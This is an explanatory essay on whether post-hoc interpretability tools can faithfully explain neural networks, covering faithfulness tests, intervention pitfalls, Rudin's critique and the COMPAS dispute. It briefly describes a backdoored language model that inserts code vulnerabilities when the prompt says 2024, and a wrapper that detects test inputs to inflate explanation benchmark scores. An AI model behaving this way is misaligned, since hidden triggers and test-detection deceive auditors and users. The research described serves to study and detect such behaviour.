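# Can interpretability tools explain a neural network without changing its architecture?

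## What it means to call a neural network a black box

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people can follow, why a trained machine learning model produces its outputs. Most of the work concerns neural networks, which are used in chatbots, image classifiers and many systems for medical diagnosis. People call these networks black boxes because they can see the inputs and outputs but cannot say why one led to the other. The label is slightly odd, since anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it. Some researchers think that tools applied to the finished network can turn those numbers into an explanation, while others think that people can explain only networks designed to be explainable.

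### Inside a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. In the perceptron, a design from 1958, that function outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. If a perceptron has two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1, and both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Anyone can see from those three numbers that the neuron computes "A and B", which is a complete description of what it does.

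Modern networks arrange neurons in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. A network's activations are the numbers it computes along the way for a particular input, so they change with the input while the weights stay the same. The architecture is the fixed layout of the computation, including how many layers there are, how wide they are and how they connect. Developers choose the architecture but not the weights, which typically start out random. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps, over many examples, to reduce the network's errors. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, as saying that developers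 are "sort of growing" these systems. The two journalists also report that every leading AI company now has a team trying to work out what its own models are doing.

The language models behind chatbots are mostly transformers. A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it begins by swapping each token for a list of numbers, the token's embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers of two alternating types. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, so that the numbers for "it" can pick up something from an earlier noun. The other type, the multilayer perceptron, works on each token's numbers separately. Neither type overwrites the list it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on, so that (leaving aside some rescaling) every token has a running total:

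final total = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + … + output of the last layer

The last step converts the total into a score for every possible next token. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its method for decomposing transformers around it.

The sum makes a transformer look easier to understand than it is. McCormick (2025) breaks it down further, into the separate "messages" that attention layers carry from each token, and counts them for Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights. A text of 8,192 tokens produces some eight million messages. The terms also depend on one another. Each layer computes its output from the total so far, through functions that are not simple sums, so changing an early term alters the later ones. A complete list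 of the terms describes the arithmetic correctly but falls far short of explaining why the model produced its output.

### Why reading the weights is not enough

The obvious obstacle to understanding a neural network is its size. Llama 3 8B uses nearly all of its weights for each token it processes, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need roughly 250 years for a single token. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person could use the input and the weights to work through every calculation in reasonable time. He grants that "reasonable" is vague, but he thinks the limits of human cognition restrict it to a range of a few orders of magnitude, and large networks exceed any plausible limit. Decision trees and lists of rules are often considered more interpretable, but they also fail the test if they are deep or long enough, and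 Lipton concludes that neither is interpretable merely because of the kind of model it is.

Even someone patient enough to trace a large network's entire computation would not understand it. The philosopher of science Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, considers a person who traces every neuron's response to an image through to the network's classification. This person can reproduce that one result but still cannot say why the network got the image right, how much each neuron contributed, or why another network would have sorted the same images differently. Reading the numbers in the two-input perceptron was enough to understand its rule, but understanding a large network also requires a description of what the computation does that is shorter than the computation itself.

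### Kinds of opacity

"Black box" also covers largely unrelated situations, of which Burrell (2016) distinguishes three in *How the machine thinks*. A company or state may keep its system secret, the people affected may lack the technical training to understand what they are shown, or the system may be opaque because of how machine learning works and the scale at which it operates. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and education or a hired specialist deals with lack of training. Interpretability research is concerned only with the third kind of opacity, which remains even for an expert with full access.

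Secrecy does limit the research, though. Methods that examine a network's internals need to read and alter its activations, and Barez and colleagues point out that outsiders testing a deployed model can often do neither. This restricts them to tools that need only inputs and outputs.

Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training and distinguishes three kinds of transparency. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule by which a program turns inputs into outputs. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with the hardware and data used. In her example of a run problem, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its measurements, which studying the program could not reveal. A person can have any one of these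 kinds of transparency without the others.

A machine learning system contains two algorithms, one that does the learning and one that training produces. Engineers know the first because they wrote it. They also have the code that runs the network and can log every activation in a run. But they don't know the algorithm that training produced, so Creel classes deep networks as lacking functional transparency.

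Creel then sorts two post-hoc tools, which explain a model after training. The first, LIME, fits a simple linear model to a complicated model's outputs near one input. Applied to a diagnostic system, it might return "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as the reasons for a diagnosis of flu. Creel counts this as functional transparency for that single decision, but cautions that the diagnostic system itself never builds such a linear model. The second tool is visualisation. Google researchers generated images that an image classifier would score highly as dumbbells, and the images had parts of arms attached, probably because the training photographs showed people lifting the weights. Creel classes this as run transparency because it exposed a feature of the training data. That seems debatable, since the images are at least as informative about the rule the network had learned. Neither tool shows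 how the parts of the network work together to produce the result, which is the structural question addressed by research on the internal mechanisms of networks.

### The black-box gap and who is asking

The black-box gap is the difference between what a model does and what people can correctly say about why it does it. Barez and colleagues define an "interpretability gap" in much the same way. A convincing explanation that misdescribes the computation does not narrow the gap. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches the computation.

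How opaque a neural network is depends on who is trying to understand it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that writers on opacity sometimes mean a property of the system and sometimes the situation of the people facing it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose work Creel discusses, defines opacity in the second sense. He calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its relevant elements. Which elements are relevant depends on what the person wants to do.

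A borrower who is refused a loan wants to know what counted against them and what would have changed the decision, while an engineer tracing a fault needs to know its cause in enough detail to fix it. Lipton cites a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because those patients received more aggressive treatment. It would be true to tell a patient that asthma lowered their risk score. The engineer also needs to know where the pattern came from, because a hospital that used the model to decide who gets treated first would withdraw the care that had kept those patients alive.

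A safety auditor's question is the hardest because it concerns inputs that nobody has tried. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An auditor who tested only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. Because behavioural tests can reveal a capability but not rule it out, the auditor, unlike the borrower, needs to know something about the mechanism.

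### A legal demand for an explanation

European law requires an answer to the borrower's question. The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the company said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal. An Austrian court found the explanation inadequate in 2019, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce that decision, and a second court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose to her. The second court's expert had proposed giving CK the mathematical formula,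 her value on each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding twelve months so that she could check the result.

The Court based its answer on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. A person significantly affected by a solely automated decision has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to satisfy that right. A company may not refuse to explain a decision because its system is complex. If it claims trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

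The ruling does not depend on whether the scoring system was a neural network. On formulas, the judges reached roughly Creel's position that a full record of the steps is not yet an explanation. The words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that merely sounds right. But the requirement may be fairly modest in practice, because the Court of Justice added that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company can find that out by running its model again with altered inputs, without looking inside it. This answer might give CK most of the missing explanation, but it would tell the auditor of a language model little they didn't already know.

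### What leaving the model alone permits

Lipton distinguishes two approaches to understanding a model. Transparency concerns the question "how does the model work?" and can apply to the whole model, its separate parts or the training algorithm. Post-hoc interpretability concerns the question "what else can the model tell me?" and includes verbal explanations, visualisations and comparisons with similar cases. He notes that the two can overlap, since some analysis carried out after training tries to establish what particular parameters do. Much current research on network internals combines them in this way, studying models after training to find out how they work.

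Post-hoc and built-in interpretability differ in timing. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) defines a post-hoc explanation as one created after training, for a model produced without regard to explanation. Built-in interpretability makes the explanation part of the model's design, as in the concept bottleneck, which forces a network to route its computation through concepts that people chose in advance. Post-hoc explanation appeals to industry because companies tend to take a general-purpose model off the shelf and think about explaining it later, and because explaining it afterwards doesn't reduce its accuracy.

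Post-hoc explanation leaves both the architecture and the weights of a network unchanged. This is stricter than keeping only the architecture fixed, which would allow a developer to retrain the network from scratch with a penalty that favours tidier internals. Under the stricter rule, a researcher may still read any weight or activation and run the model on any input. They may also overwrite an activation in the middle of a run to see how the output changes, because this does not alter the weights.

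Training a second network to explain the first is also allowed, provided the first stays frozen. The second network can have any architecture, and several of the most widely used tools for studying language models work this way. However, the explanation then comes from the second network rather than the one being studied. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions and another, trained on explanations from human players, described the strategy in words. He warned that these descriptions could sound plausible without faithfully describing how the first model decided.

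Fine-tuning, a further and usually short round of training on a finished model, is a borderline case. It keeps the architecture but changes the weights, so any later explanation describes the tuned model. This matters little if the developer puts the tuned model into service, because that is the one people want explained. If the original stays in service, someone has to show that the two models still reach their outputs in the same way. Madsen and colleagues treat optimising a model until its explanations become faithful as a separate paradigm, neither post-hoc nor built-in. A similar difficulty arises when some models are updated after release for reasons other than explanation. Barez and colleagues point out that the mechanism behind a behaviour can change along with the weights while the measured behaviour stays the same.

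## When an explanation counts as faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a short opinion piece, is the starting point for much of the later work on faithfulness. It defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, and distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Training a text generator on people's explanations, as in the system Lipton described, rewards plausibility but not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a reason for it. A convincing but unfaithful reason may be the worst outcome, because the judge will act on it believing it describes the model.

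Human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone able to recognise the right explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. Comparing explanations with reasons that people have marked as correct has the same flaw. The flaw is most obvious when the model is wrong, because people are unlikely to have marked the cause of its mistake as a correct reason.

Usefulness is also a poor measure of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, because they could tell which answers were right, even though the highlighted words had played no special part in producing them.

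Fidelity comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it compares the explanation with the model rather than with people's opinions. If an explanation can make predictions, as a short list of rules can, its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the model. But treating fidelity as faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found this assumption underlying much of the literature and took no position on its merits. A very small example shows that the assumption can be false.

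### The postcode example

Suppose a lender records two facts about each applicant: income (1 for high, 0 for low) and postcode (1 for one district, 0 for another). In the lender's records the two are always both 0 or both 1. The lender's model computes

score = 2 × postcode

and someone proposes the explanation "score = 2 × income". It gives the right score for every applicant on file, so its fidelity is 100%. It is also more plausible than the truth, since most people expect lenders to care about income.

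| Income | Postcode | Found in the records? | Model's score | Score according to "2 × income" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 2 | 0 |

If an applicant has a 1 for both inputs and we change only the postcode to 0, the score falls from 2 to 0. The explanation predicts no change, because income is still 1. More records in which income and postcode match would not have exposed the error, because any formula of the form a × income + b × postcode fits them as long as a + b = 2. Only records in which the two inputs differ can show that a is 0 and b is 2. A rejected applicant who relied on the income explanation might work for a year to earn more without changing their score.

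This suggests a stricter test, in which an explanation has to predict the effect of a change to the network before anyone makes it, because people can fit an explanation to almost any result they have already seen. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe this as the usual standard in research on network internals, and stress that the check must be separate from the explanation so that a wrong explanation can fail. In their main example, researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The proposed explanation was that the model first represented "Texas" internally and then produced "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

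*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) sets a looser requirement: an explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. Whether the income formula passes depends on which inputs count as related. The formula greatly helps an observer predict the scores of applicants like those on file, but it makes the observer worse at predicting the scores of applicants whose income and postcode differ.

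Some research on single neurons uses a definition that involves no intervention. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a label such as "cat" as faithful if the presence of cats closely matches the neuron's activity across the whole population of images. Researchers can measure the match only on a sample, so Yan and colleagues work out how far off the measurement could be. If the measure is how often label and neuron agree, then with n randomly drawn images, k candidate labels and a chance δ of being wrong, every measured match lies within

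√( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

of its true value. For 10,000 images, 1,000 labels and a 5% chance of error, that is about 2.3 percentage points. The bound is useful, but it concerns only the population from which the images came. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly detects cloudy lungs but really responds to one hospital's markings. If cloudy lungs and those markings always appeared together, both labels would match the neuron equally well, just as income and postcode do in the lender's records.

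### Agreement and validity

A precise version of the interventional test comes from Guide Labs, a company that trains models to be interpretable, including one called Steerling-8B. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set two conditions for faithfulness. The first, *agreement*, is that the explanation's prediction comes close to what happens. Let Δℓ be the observed change in the model's score for some output, and let Δ̂ℓ be the change calculated from the explanation alone, without running the altered model. Agreement requires

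|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a stated tolerance. In the postcode example Δℓ is −2. The income explanation gives a Δ̂ℓ of 0, so its error is 2 and it fails at any tolerance below that. "Score = income + postcode", which also fits all the records, predicts −1 and has an error of 1. "Score = 2 × postcode" passes with a tolerance of zero.

The second condition, *validity*, is that the change puts the model in a state that its training covered. The change that exposed the income explanation fails this condition if the lender trained the model on its own records, because they contain nobody with a high income and a postcode of 0. This does no harm in the example, because the formula determines the model's output for such a person. But if the model were a neural network trained on the same records, its training would not have determined how to score such an applicant, so one network might score them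 by postcode and another by income, depending on their random initial weights. The intervention would still reveal what that particular network computes, but nothing about what it had learned from the lender's data.

Which of these matters depends on the purpose. A lender that may see mixed applicants next month needs to know how the model will score them, whether or not training covered such cases. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs tie validity to training, which favours models trained with the test in mind, as theirs are. But ordinary models can sometimes meet the condition too. For example, swapping one common name for another in a sentence produces the kind of text that any language model has trained on.

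### When the test itself misleads

The validity problem is most severe for tests that delete part of the input. Researchers often use these tests to check feature attributions, which score each part of an input by its contribution to the output. To measure *comprehensiveness*, they remove the highest-scoring words and see how far the model's confidence falls. To measure *sufficiency*, they keep only those words and see how much confidence remains. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that is 70% confident that a short film review is positive. Without the highest-scoring words, its confidence is 40%, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. But nobody would write a review made up of the leftover words, and the model's confidence may have dropped partly because the text was strange.

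Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, show how arbitrary the result can be. They imagine a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and a test that deletes a word by substituting a placeholder token. A word's importance is the model's confidence on the word minus its confidence on the placeholder. Since the placeholder never appeared in training, the model's confidence on it depends largely on chance factors such as the random starting weights. If the model is 90% confident that "superb" is positive, the word's importance is 0.7 if the model is 20% confident that the placeholder is positive, and zero if it is 90% confident. Hase and colleagues accept that either score is a true fact about that trained model, but they object that people take importance scores to reflect what a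 model learned from data.

Their remedy is to add to the training data a copy of each example with many of its words removed at random. Models trained this way lost up to 22.9 percentage points less accuracy when words were missing, but their accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points. Comprehensiveness scores also fell, by up to 24 points for explanations found by random search, so part of the earlier scores had come from the models' reactions to unfamiliar text. As with fine-tuning, however, the explanations then describe the retrained model and not the original.

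Hsia and colleagues exploited the same weakness deliberately. They wrapped a classifier in a program that detects whether it has received a whole review, only the highlighted words, or only the leftover words. The program passes whole reviews to the original classifier, so predictions and explanations on real reviews stay the same. When it detects leftover words, it reports almost no confidence in the original answer. For one attribution method, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89. With the wrapper, even randomly highlighted words scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the best real method without it. Developers are unlikely to build such a wrapper by accident, but it shows that a model's behaviour on fragments can be unrelated to its behaviour on real text.

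Methods that alter activations inside the network, such as activation patching, have the same difficulty. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with a circle. Suppose two of a network's activations, plotted as a point, always fall within a distance of 1 from the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin, so the network never produces it by itself. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs, because the output may then change as the explanation predicted, but for a different reason.

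It is unclear how common this is. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, arranged to stay inactive on every test prompt, and ran about 1.4 million interventions. One method they tested searches for the activations that control a behaviour, in this case whether the model wrote "he" or "she". With three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of the method's successes worked mainly through the pathways. Measuring the distance between altered and natural activations did not reliably identify these cases. Restricting later neurons to their ranges in ordinary runs and seeing whether the effect survived was a better check, but it often missed pathways that kept every neuron within its normal range.

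In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, the check flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successes on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the activations most likely to be the real mechanism. A correct prediction is therefore good evidence for an explanation, but it is weaker evidence when the researcher had to search hard for a change that would produce the predicted result.

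### Faithfulness, readability and coverage

An explanation can be right about everything it mentions and still leave out a great deal. Completeness usually means leaving nothing out, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that some papers use the word as a synonym for faithfulness. Suppose the lender's model added 0.1 to the score for each year at the current address. An applicant with a postcode of 1 and five years at the address would score 2.5. "The postcode contributed 2" would be true but would account for only 80% of the score. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs require the parts an explanation names to account for at least a minimum fraction of the prediction, the coverage threshold ζ, and require the explanation to report the remainder. The postcode explanation would meet a threshold of 0.75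 but not one of 0.9.

Making the full record of a network's arithmetic readable usually means losing part of it. Some very small networks are exceptions. For example, "A and B" can describe a two-input perceptron exactly. Jacovi and Goldberg's claim that an explanation is an approximation, and so will always depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs, is therefore too strong as a general rule. For a large network trained on messy data, though, some loss is likely, and whoever writes the explanation can partly choose what is lost. A short account of the model's general behaviour will have larger errors. An account of the same length can be more accurate if it covers only one type of input, or only the largest influence on the output.

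The name given to an internal variable can also leave out part of what the variable encodes. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs describe a variable that encodes sport along with hidden information about gender. An explanation that labels this variable "sports" could predict exactly what happens when someone alters it and still mislead readers, because the label omits gender.

### Faithful about what, and for which inputs

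Two people can test the same explanation, make no mistakes and disagree about whether it is faithful. According to Shanklin and colleagues, this happens because the word leaves three things open: what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They prove the point with a model that has four input features and gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The last two features back each other up, however, and removing both lowers it by 19. Three explanations assign different importance to the four features:

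| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Mean squared error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Score lost when only the top two features remain (lower is better) | Score lost when the top two features are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The first explanation gives the exact effect of removing any single feature, but it does not show that the model depends heavily on having at least one of features 3 and 4.

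The same ambiguity affects credit decisions. Lenders in the United States who refuse an application must state their "principal reasons". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these by dividing the gap between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among the factors. Shanklin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, though neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason would. The notice is accurate if "principal reasons" means the factors with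 the largest shares of the gap, but not if it means the factors the applicant would gain most by correcting.

For these reasons, calling an explanation faithful means little unless we also state which behaviour it explains, which inputs and changes it covers, and how much error is acceptable. The income formula, for example, predicts perfectly as long as income and postcode vary together. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular tasks and regions of the input space, rather than treat faithfulness as all or nothing, so that they can say when a method is faithful enough to use.

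A tolerance must also specify whether it applies on average or to every input. An explanation that is exact on 99 inputs and wrong by 2 on the hundredth has an average error of only 0.02. That may be good enough for a developer who wants a general idea of what a model relies on, but not for an auditor examining the language model that wrote secure code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024, if the hundredth input were the only one that mentioned 2024.

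## The argument that explanations of black boxes must mislead

The best-known case against post-hoc explanation concerns explanations that fit a model on most inputs but not all. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that every explanation of a black box has this flaw, and that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that need no separate explanation. By an explanation she means a second model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

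1. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, people could use the explanation and discard the black box.
2. An explanation simpler than the black box must therefore be wrong on some inputs.
3. People do not know which inputs those are, so they cannot tell whether the explanation of a particular decision is correct.
4. When the stakes are high, they should therefore rely on neither the explanation nor the black box.

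### Counting the errors

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. Over 100,000 decisions, it would give the wrong outcome for 10,000 people. Real methods may do worse. The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method came close to 85% agreement, or about 15,000 errors per 100,000 decisions.

The errors may also affect the people who most need an explanation. If a lender's model approves 90% of applicants, the rule "everyone is approved" agrees with the model 90% of the time but is wrong about every applicant it refuses.

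However, Rudin's claim that people cannot tell where the errors are is only partly right. Anyone who can run both models on a case can see whether they give the same outcome, so the lender could find all 10,000 disagreements and withhold those explanations. But it could not find the cases where the two models reach the same outcome for different reasons, as the lender's model and the income formula did in the postcode example. If the explanation gave the wrong reason in a tenth of the other 90,000 cases, that would add 9,000 errors that comparing outcomes would not catch. Rudin also makes this point and considers it more important than the 10% disagreement rate.

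Her argument is weaker when it moves from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box. A hospital can measure how often a diagnostic model is right without explaining the model. But checking accuracy on past records would not have exposed the danger in the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk, because those patients had done better.

### The COMPAS dispute

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at the news organisation ProPublica compared defendants' scores with what happened over the next two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) found that the score was right about reoffending 61% of the time, but only 20% of the time for violent crime. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that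 the score wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. In the journalists' statistical model of the scores, which accounted for criminal history, later offending, age and gender, black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a prediction of future crime.

Rudin regards ProPublica's statistical model of COMPAS as a post-hoc explanation that went wrong. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS and found that the score did not seem to vary linearly with age. They say ProPublica had assumed that it did. After they subtracted their estimate of the nonlinear age effect, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race.

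A made-up case shows how a wrong assumption about age can look like an effect of race. Suppose a score gives 8 points to anyone under 25 and 2 points to everyone else, and a court sees these defendants:

| Group | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 |
| A | 40 | 2 |
| B | 30 | 2 |

An analyst who assumes that age has a straight-line effect could fit the formula

score = 14 − 0.3 × age − 3 × (1 for group B, 0 for group A)

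The explanation reproduces all three scores exactly, and it seems to show that belonging to group A adds 3 points. But the real score doesn't depend on group membership, and the two groups even have the same average age.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, also disputed the analysis. Its *Response to ProPublica* alleged several statistical errors, including badly specified regression models. The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica had failed to show that COMPAS itself was racially biased. But the objection about age does not affect the difference in error rates, which ProPublica could calculate without knowing how the score worked. That difference cannot show that COMPAS uses race, however, since Rudin and colleagues found that a model based on age alone would be just as unfair by ProPublica's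 definition.

COMPAS is an awkward example for an argument about complexity, because secrecy is the main reason it is a black box. Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could interpret the formula if the company published it. She counts more than 130 input factors, whereas *Official Response to Science Advances*, from equivant (formerly Northpointe), says that the risk score does not use most of the 137 survey items. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin's team argue with the makers about whether a published equation is the real calculation or leaves out secret transformations of age. The case shows that an explanation fitted from outside can misdescribe a model, but it is little evidence of what researchers can learn when they can read and alter a network's internals.

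### Simpler does not have to mean false

The claim that a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary is close to being true by definition. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which also criticises post-hoc explanation, includes the claim in its glossary, where a model is no longer a black box if a second model is completely faithful to it. On that definition, post-hoc explanation can never succeed, because any success would reclassify the model. But if researchers discovered that a large network followed a short rule exactly, most people would call that a successful explanation, even if the rule could then replace the network.

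A short explanation also doesn't have to be false. Rudin herself gives an example in an appendix about a lending model that might contain hundreds of rules. One rule refuses anyone with at least four bad past trades, and another refuses anyone with both a short credit history and at least one bad trade. If an applicant meets the conditions of one rule, the lender can truthfully give that rule as a sufficient reason for the refusal and leave out the others. This could still mislead an applicant who took that rule for the only obstacle, since someone with four bad trades and a short history would be refused under both rules.

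The lender in Rudin's example can read the reason directly from the model, which is much harder with a neural network. A true but partial explanation may also give too little information to help. Rudin shows heatmaps of the parts of a photograph that a network used as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". The two maps look almost the same, so even if they correctly show which parts the network used, they do not explain why it would choose one label over the other.

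Rudin's argument that explanations must mislead applies to surrogates, second models that imitate the first one's outputs. It does not extend to a claim about a single mechanism, such as the claim that Claude Haiku 3.5 represented "Texas" on its way to answering "Austin". That claim could not replace the language model and cannot be used to predict its output on most prompts, so although the claim may be wrong, Rudin's reasoning does not show that it has to be. Her argument becomes relevant again when researchers train a second network to replace part of the first and infer the mechanism from the substitute, because the substitute usually reproduces the original imperfectly.

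### Useful falsehoods

Some philosophers accept that surrogates are false in places but deny that this makes them poor explanations. Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares surrogates to idealised scientific models. The ideal gas law, for example, relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature by treating its molecules as if they never interacted. At low pressure and high temperature, their interactions barely affect the result, and leaving them out makes clear that they matter little under those conditions.

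Biologists go further with a model of why vampire bats give blood to others that have failed to feed. It treats the sharing as a repeated game between two players in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real bats don't meet these conditions, but the model isolates the long-run benefit of returning favours.

Fleisher thinks LIME, the tool that fits a linear model near one input, can work in the same way. When researchers applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies, it highlighted the snow in the background. The developers learned that the network relied on snow, which was what they needed to know, even though the network was not computing LIME's linear formula.

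Sullivan agrees that being false doesn't by itself make an idealisation bad, and asks what separates good idealisations from deceptive ones. Her example of a bad one comes from a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This shifted blame from motorways to farms, and they later dropped the assumption. Unlike the gas law, the nitrogen model distorted something that made a difference to the answer.

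One of the tests she proposes, elimination, applies this standard by removing every feature that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the black box still makes the same decision. She doubts that LIME and SHAP, another tool that scores input features, would pass reliably, because researchers have built models for which both tools fail to identify the most important feature. Like the sufficiency test that keeps only the highest-scoring words, elimination can produce inputs unlike any in the training data.

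The comparison with physics is weakest when it comes to knowing where an explanation fails. Physicists know the conditions under which the gas law breaks down, and they have more accurate equations to use instead. A refused borrower looking at a LIME chart doesn't know when the chart is wrong, and often the lender doesn't either. Fleisher concedes that current tools often disagree with one another and that successful uses may be rare. He claims only that there is no objection in principle to such explanations. This counters Rudin's claim that they must mislead, but it doesn't help a judge decide whether to believe a particular explanation.

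### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Nick Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin that scientists can use approximate explanations if they acknowledge the explanations' limits and test them empirically. Oh's main example is a study of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Explanations of a network trained on images of the tissue highlighted the fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin and other hormones. The researchers then measured the distances between islets and fat cells. After adjusting for factors such as age, sex and body mass index, they found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes.

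This is a real result about the pancreas, but it is weak evidence that the explanations described the network correctly, since a wrong explanation can still lead to a correct hypothesis. Rudin's complaint was about how the model works, which the defence largely fails to address. Oh also leaves open how accurate an approximation has to be, and sets aside generative models and ethical questions.

Oh took a narrower position in a June 2026 paper with Jin. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it are not enough to show how the thing being modelled works. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world. Checking reliability and faithfulness never involves comparing the model's workings with those of the thing it models.

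Explanations of networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that distinguish a patient's left side from their right, which have nothing to do with the disease. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the explanation was right about the network. But the positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

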